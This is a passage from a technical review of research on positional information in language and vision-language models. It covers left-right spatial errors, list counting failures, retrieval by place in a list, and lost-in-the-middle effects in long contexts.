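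This also weakens the explanation that flattening the image into a single sequence destroys its layout. InternVL3's language model uses ordinary one-dimensional RoPE, yet the 8B version answers 93% of the left-right questions in CV-Bench correctly. Qwen3-VL-4B, whose language model uses separate row and column numbers, gets the same score. Token order matters more when a model encodes parts of an image separately. Splitting each image into two tiles lowered InternVL3-2B's accuracy from 73% to 67%, and swapping the tiles lowered it further to 63%.

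The language model can partly make up for missing order information in the image tokens. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the order of the objects from these tokens, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and the language model formed its own order information in its middle layers.

### Does attention favour text?

Qi and colleagues propose that the language model makes little use of image positions because the vectors for image tokens are too long. In LLaVA-1.5, their lengths range from about 10 to 1,000, while those for text tokens are about 1 or less. Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns to reduce the resulting attention scores, and that the position signal from RoPE shrinks with them.

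The argument leaves out that LLaVA's language model rescales each hidden state before computing queries and keys, so a longer input vector does not directly produce a larger attention score. Length can still affect the score indirectly, because a layer's output changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

Retraining with shorter image vectors raised accuracy on a synthetic spatial test from 57% to 59%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers raised it to 65%. The second gain is consistent with late layers losing useful spatial detail, but middle layers also contain more local detail about shape and colour, which may also have contributed.

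A model that attends little to the image in late layers may still be using information from it. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped hidden states between runs on an image and its mirror image. Swapping those of the image tokens changed answers in the early layers but not in the late ones, while swapping those of the text tokens had more effect with depth. By the late layers, the model had already moved the information it needed into the text tokens.

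### From patches to words

Kang and colleagues argue that the language model writes each object's location onto the word for that object. In their simplified account, attention from the word "cup" lands on the patch p that shows the cup. After averaging over many objects to remove their identity, the location signal on the word is

Δ(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − average of ψ),

where ψ(p) is the patch's position code and M is a fixed matrix. The term in brackets is the positional basis of the image tokens, so the word receives a transformed copy of it.

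The test was to add location signals to object words in eleven models. Signals chosen to reverse the answer did so in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise of the same size. This is causal evidence that the language model's answers depend on locations stored in its hidden states, which counts against the third link in its simplest form.

The signal's effect on the answer depends on the layer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) shifted the same kind of signal from one quarter of the image to another in ten models. The shift affected the answer when made in middle to deep layers but had almost no effect in the first few. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, the effect at the object word nearly vanished in eight models.

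That last result may partly reflect the timing of the measurement. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters right after the prompt, when a model that reasons before answering is not yet choosing one. In three models, they repeated the test just before the model wrote its answer letter, and the signal again favoured the intended answer.

Kang and colleagues also looked at errors that two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2, made without any intervention. Wrong answers tended to occur with wrong location signals on the object words. Blurring parts of the image suggested that LLaVA's encoder had often failed to find the object, while Llama's errors seemed to arise after the encoder. These results are correlations, and the researchers call their diagnosis preliminary. Even if they are right about LLaVA, failing to find an object is a different problem from finding it and then losing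 its position.

### Knowing where objects are and comparing them

A model can represent the locations of two objects and still fail to compare them. Suppose a cup is in column 3 and a plate is in column 11. The distance between them is 8 whichever object comes first, so a model can't use it to distinguish "the cup is left of the plate" from "the plate is left of the cup". It could instead use the signed difference, which is 3 − 11 = −8 for the cup relative to the plate and +8 for the plate relative to the cup.

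Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for scores that match images with captions. If a score depends only on which words a caption contains, it gives the same value to two captions with the same words in a different order, however good the encoder is. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's usual score, which depends on word order, but CLIP still chose the correct left-right caption only 49.6% of the time.

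Their alternative finds the patches that best match each noun, averages those patches' grid coordinates, and takes the signed difference between the averages. It does much better than CLIP's usual score with the same frozen encoder, and they conclude that the encoder retains direction. However, the method takes the coordinates from the patches' known places in the grid, not from their vectors. The result shows that a cup's features stay at the cup's patches, but the method would work even if every vector had lost its position information.

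Other evidence separates the two steps. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects were the same. In a CLIP encoder, attention stayed mostly within each object in the first half of the network and then moved between objects. Problems in either stage could stop a model from learning a general solution. The task involves colour and shape, so the results support a two-stage account but don't show how models handle left and right.

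*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in vision-language models, an object's position becomes readable before its relation to other objects does, and that the model doesn't need the object's exact outline. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), copying image tokens from another run restored the right answer after two objects had swapped places. When the question had been reversed, so that it asked where B was relative to A instead of A relative to B, the answer depended on hidden states in the question's text. The model therefore handles an object's position and its role in the question at least partly in different tokens.

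The errors of newer models point towards the second step. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that in most remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question asks about. A model that compared two noisy positions without bias would give opposite answers when asked about each object in turn, even when both answers were wrong. But weak position information combined with a preference for one answer could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model answers "right" when D + b is positive, where D is the column of the object asked about minus the column of the other object, and b is a bias of 3. If the cup is two columns to the left of the plate, the sum is 1 for the cup and 5 for the plate, so the model answers "right" both times.

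### Can training fix the language model alone?

Swapping parts between models gives stronger evidence. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial tasks. Cui, Yang and colleagues combined the original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model and kept all of SpatialLadder's improvement on CV-Bench's spatial questions. The reverse combination scored 4 points lower than the original model. Fixing the errors that this training removed therefore did not require a better encoder. Hannan and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning changes a model's text representations far more than its image representations.

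This fits the explanation that the errors come from captions. Few captions state which object is on the left, so ordinary training gives a model little practice in turning locations into words. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic spatial images, its accuracy on natural photographs rose from 77% to 85%. It rose to 91% when they also rewarded correct location signals on object words, so clearer location signals helped as well.

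More training data does not solve every task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on up to 10,000 examples of their two-view tasks. Performance soon levelled off, and it did so at the lowest level on the task that requires imagining a viewpoint.

### Errors from relying on position

Some spatial errors occur because a model uses position, not because it has lost it. Vision-language models, like depth probes, can judge distance by the rule that things higher in the frame are farther away. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the row numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, which changed 51% of the depth answers that followed the rule but only 17% of those that went against it. Randomly reordering the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the model needs an intact row code to use the rule.

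The model follows the rule in 85% of the questions, and the rule is correct equally often. The model makes mistakes mainly on photographs where the rule does not hold. A more precise position code would not correct these errors and might make them more common.

### Which link fails?

Interventions show that left-right answers depend on the encoder's position code, on position information that passes through the connector, and on locations that the language model attaches to words. These results support the hypothesis about the route position information takes, but not the claim that fading along this route causes errors in unmodified models. The evidence for that claim is mainly a correlation between wrong location signals and wrong answers in two older models. The SpatialLadder result is evidence against the encoder being the main cause, at least for the errors that SpatialLadder's training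 fixed.

A decisive experiment would start with questions that an unmodified model gets wrong and intervene at two points. The first would enlarge the positional part of each image token t:

x′(t) = x(t) + λ·pos(t).

The first change increases the differences between places, which adding one vector to every token would not do. The second would write each object's correct location onto its word. If the first change corrects the answer, position was too weak when it reached the language model. If only the second works, the model failed to find the objects or to transfer their locations. If neither works, the model probably fails to compare the locations. As a control, researchers could assign the same pos vectors to random places. They should also ask each question in both directions to detect a bias towards one answer.

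Researchers could test the encoder separately by training the same vision-language model with encoders that differ in how well they keep position. The three supervised vision transformers that Mannes and colleagues compared would suit this test because they share an architecture but differ widely in how much exact position they keep. If fading causes left-right errors, the model whose encoder loses the most position information should make the most errors, especially for objects in neighbouring columns.

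## Does the handling of position explain errors in counting, ordering and long contexts?

Language models have miscounted short lists, picked the wrong item from a sequence and overlooked facts in the middle of long texts. Poor handling of position doesn't seem to explain the miscounting, because probes can usually read the right count from the hidden states even when the model's answer is wrong. Position matters more when a model has to find an item by its place in a list. Models seem to overlook facts in the middle because some parts of the text influence the output more than others, which can happen even if every token's position is perfectly readable.

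### Long sequences that become nearly identical

A transformer predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared this state for a sequence and for a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, which they call representational collapse. At some length, the difference becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent, and the model must give both sequences the same answer.

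For example, suppose an attention head averages evenly over all tokens, with a value of 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for the digit 1. For n digits that are all 1 except for a final 0, the output is 1/n. Appending a second 0 makes it 2/(n + 1). If the model adds this output to a hidden-state entry of 1, the two results are 1.10 and 1.18 for n = 10, but 1.001 and 1.002 for n = 1,000. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the steps just above 1 are about 0.008, so the last two both round to 1. The signal weakens with length for the same reason as the 1/t signal for absolute position.

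The theorem assumes that the positional signal fades to nothing with distance. RoPE doesn't guarantee this, since *Round and Round We Go!* showed that a RoPE head can attend most strongly at any chosen distance. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to most current models, but similar convergence occurs in practice. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones, adding another one hardly changed the final hidden state once the string had about 50 digits. The hidden states converged more slowly when the digits were random. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states distinct.

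In tests, Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, began to name the last digit of 11…10 wrongly at about 300 digits, but was much better at naming the first digit of 01…11. A hint that the answer might not be 1 helped considerably, so the 0 could still affect the answer at those lengths. In the counting tasks, Gemini's most common answer was 100, which looks more like a guess at a familiar number than a slightly inaccurate count.

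### Short lists and wrong answers

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 on the same lists of 3 to 15 items. The models did not get steadily worse as lists grew, and they did not fail in similar ways. If collapse caused all counting errors, we would expect both a steady decline and similar failures. The table shows four of the models.

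| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |

In one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time with 10 items but only 5% of the time with 11. A gradual loss of precision can't explain such a drop. All seven models also did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings contain about four times as many tokens per item.

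When a model gave the wrong count, a linear probe on its last hidden state still gave the right one 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe with shuffled labels. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward network corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma, which made the same error. In the Qwen models, this change also introduced more errors than it corrected.

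Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for the step that produces counting errors. Five small models had to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a feed-forward network 85–93% of the way through each failing model.

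The paper describes this network as overwriting the correct count. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number was 12 before the network and 8 after it, so the network replaced one wrong answer with another. Switching it off changed the output, which shows that it contributes to the error but not that the model would otherwise have given the correct answer, 10.

The probe may also have used position, reading the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples. Each "apple" is one token and the rest of the prompt is fixed, so the count equals the last token's position minus a constant. Qwen2.5 3B's answer when one of the ten words was "banana" is consistent with this, since it counted ten apples instead of nine. Lists whose items vary in their number of tokens would separate length from count. But if the probe did read length, position information was still present in the cases where the model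 failed.

A count that can be read from a model's hidden states may still have little effect on its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that the count was readable at every depth in six open models. In three of them, shifting the hidden states of all the items along the count directions changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift. In the other three, the answer did not change.

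Loss of position information is therefore a poor explanation for errors on lists of up to 15 items. It remains a plausible explanation for errors on long runs of the same token, where the hidden states are nearly identical.

### Addition and a fractured position code

Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits, with each digit as a token. It correctly solved over 99% of new sums with numbers of these lengths, but less than 20% on average when the numbers had fewer than five digits. In language models, the similarity between two positional averages changes smoothly with position, but in this transformer it jumped, splitting the similarity matrix into blocks. Song and Zhong believe this lack of smoothness limits the model's arithmetic.

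The format of the sums could explain both the geometry and the errors. Not counting spaces, the first five tokens of every training sum are digits, so the plus sign comes at position 6 at the earliest. In "27+35", it comes at position 3, where the training sums had only digits. A model could fail on such a sum even with a perfectly smooth position code.

The same format would also create breaks in the positional averages, because the average hidden state at a position partly reflects the tokens that usually appear there. Position 5 always holds a digit of the first number, while position 6 holds a plus sign in about a sixth of the sums, so the average can change abruptly between them. Song and Zhong report similar results with relative position embeddings. Models with these embeddings add no position vector at the input, so the breaks must come from the tokens and what the layers compute.

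Smoothness is not enough for a model to handle new lengths, either. The models that Dong and colleagues studied had smooth position curves, and many still failed beyond their context window. The fractured geometry is therefore more likely to be a result of the training format than the cause of the errors. Adding short sums to the training data would help test this. If accuracy rose while the geometry stayed fractured, the geometry could not be causing the errors. Training with a penalty on abrupt changes, but without short sums, would test whether smoother geometry alone improves accuracy.

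### Labels for places in a list

An item's place in a list differs from its token position, since the third item might start at token 12 or token 40. Prakash and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can store a label for each item's place, such as "third", in that item's hidden state. To retrieve an item by place, the model identifies which place the question refers to and attends to the item with the matching label. Enouen and Galhotra call these labels ordering IDs and tested how they depend on the position scheme.

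The experiment used three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first applies RoPE and global attention in every layer. The second also applies RoPE in every layer, but half its layers attend only to a sliding window of 128 tokens. The third has the same sliding windows but no positional encoding in its global layers. At layer 15, one linear probe was trained to predict each item's place in a list of 20 boxes, and another to predict the object in the box. The table gives results for the versions trained with a context window of 16,000 tokens.

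| | RoPE | Sliding window, RoPE everywhere | Sliding window, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, place in list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe accuracy, object | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Retrieval by place | 17.6% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Retrieval by content | 58.2% | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Finding one key among four similar ones | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Finding all values for one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |

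The retrieval shares come from activation patching. In the test with similar keys, each key has four words, two of which are the same in every key.

Removing RoPE from the global layers made items' places in the list harder to read and shifted retrieval towards content, while object information stayed intact. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the local layers attend to too little of the list to number its items, and that the global layers must infer the order without an explicit signal. Less reliable place labels could then explain the shift in retrieval.

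But the labels and the mechanism don't always change together. Adding sliding windows alone made the labels slightly harder to read, yet the model retrieved by place slightly more often. All three models relied mostly on content in this task, whereas retrieval by place was the most common mechanism in the larger RoPE models.

Enouen and Galhotra also argue that the shift towards content explains the results in the last two rows, because matching by content finds everything relevant but confuses similar keys. However, the shift can explain only part of the loss on similar keys. After further training with a context window of 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 82.6% for the RoPE model, 57.4% with sliding windows and 46.8% with sliding windows and NoPE. The sliding windows alone account for 25 of the 36 points lost, but barely changed the balance between place and content.

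### Counting from the end

Finding an item by its position is hard even for some models that count well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists with three worked examples and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3.5 9B always counted the items correctly. In lists of 20 letters, it found the nth letter from the start 84% of the time, but the nth from the end only 16%. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters in 27% of trials.

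The causal mask is a likely reason for the difference. When the model processes an item, it has access only to that item and the text before it, so it can label the item "18th" but not "third from the end". To find the third item from the end of a 20-item list later, the model has to compute 20 + 1 − 3 = 18 and then look up the 18th item. It could get this conversion wrong without having lost any position information.

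Results with reasoning are consistent with this explanation. When Qwen3.6 35B could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning first, its average accuracy over forward and backward questions rose from 63% to 94%, with most of the gain on backward questions. Reasoning didn't help the 2B and 4B models. Training a small set of extra weights on position questions raised Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy at reading backward indices in Python code from 17% to 71%. Such a large gain from a small change suggests that much of the necessary information was already available.

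### Why the ends of a text have more influence

Models have a different problem with long texts. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that models such as GPT-3.5 used information best when it was at the start or end of a text and worst when it was in the middle. Later work found that attention itself favoured both ends, whatever the text contained there.

Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of early tokens by counting paths. With a causal mask, information can only move forward, but it can pass through any of the tokens in between. In a model with five tokens and three attention layers, the first token has 15 paths to the last token's final state, the fourth token has 3 and the last token has 1. Each path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it. The sum of these weights over all of a token's paths sets only an upper limit on how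 much that token can affect the output, so a token with many paths may still have little effect. They call the loss of sensitivity to some tokens over-squashing, a term for squeezing information from many places through a bottleneck in a network.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that in a network with only causal attention, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's own state forward. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include them by describing each layer as

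R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and λ is the share of the update that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each input token's influence on the last token.

The simplest example has three tokens and even attention. The table shows the influence of the first, middle and last token, in per cent.

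| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Half attention, half residual (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |
| 4 | 89, 10, 1 | 56, 24, 20 |

With the residual connection, the middle token has the least influence after two or three layers. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) defines neglect of the middle as a higher average influence per token at both ends than between them. This pattern is gone by the fourth layer because the first token is starting to dominate. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token becomes more dominant with depth unless the values of λ shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

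Position schemes that favour nearby tokens shift influence towards the end, but decay and a causal mask don't necessarily produce a U-shape. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* derives the influence of a token x places back after t layers of attention with an ALiBi slope of m. Up to constant factors, it has a single peak at

x = t / (eᵐ − 1).

With 32 layers and a slope of 0.1, influence peaks about 300 tokens back. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it would be greatest around token 700 and lower at both ends, which is the opposite of neglecting the middle. Including residual connections in the theory can resolve this mismatch because they preserve the influence of the last tokens.

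### Testing the theory

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their account on 30 combinations of ten language models and up to three text collections. They estimated λ for each layer and compared each input token's predicted influence with its measured influence, which is how strongly the model's top prediction responds to small changes in that token. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the text's length to match the measured influence. For a theory without residual connections, the figure was 62%.

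The match is most informative for the ALiBi models, where the prediction uses only the mask, the fixed slopes and λ. For RoPE models, the researchers used average attention patterns from the trained network, so the prediction already contains much of what training produced. The values of λ also come from trained models. The theory therefore shows how influence builds up through the layers, but not that architecture alone determines the result.

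Training data probably matters too. In the small models studied in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the U-shape appeared only when the right answer in training was usually at the start or the end. Barbero and colleagues think that models learn to favour recent tokens because these are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) describes a related account, in which training tasks that require recall of the whole input combine with the causal mask to favour early tokens, while tasks that mainly require recall of recent text favour late ones.

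### Low influence is different from lost position

None of these theories involves a middle token's position becoming harder to read from its hidden state. A model could store every token's exact position and still give the middle tokens little weight. Conversely, a model with no positional encoding and no mask treats all positions equally because it cannot distinguish them.

Influence also differs from success at retrieval, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two for future work. Average influence may be low in the middle of a text because most predictions don't depend on the tokens there, yet a head can still find a fact in the middle when a question matches it closely. Suppose the matching token scores 10 points above all the others. It receives 96% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, and still receives 75% if its position in the middle lowers its score by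 2 points. In a text of a million tokens, those shares fall to 2% and 0.3%. The same bias could therefore be harmless in a short text and serious in a long one.

Task scores alone can't separate these causes. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* points out that the scores also depend on the difficulty of the question and the length of the text. A clearer test would be to move one fact through a long text and record, at each place, whether a probe can read the fact's position, how much attention the fact receives, and whether the answer is right. If accuracy and attention both fell in the middle while the probe did equally well everywhere, a loss of position information could not be the cause of the drop in accuracy.

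### How current models handle long contexts

Some language models no longer neglect the middle of a long text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted stated facts almost perfectly from every part of the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed a U-shaped pattern, and its accuracy at drawing inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle. Neglect of the middle also depends on the kind of question. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found none when Claude looked up facts with unique identifiers, even with 97.5% of its context window full.

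Input length can itself cause errors. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as repeating a series of words.

Newer models do much better on a test that combines length with order. OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark places eight identical requests in a long conversation and asks for one of them by number, so a model can't succeed by matching content alone. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. Simon Willison reports on his blog that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4 and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

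These scores show that a model can keep track of order over very long texts, but not whether the gain came from a better position code, a different balance of attention or more training on such tasks.
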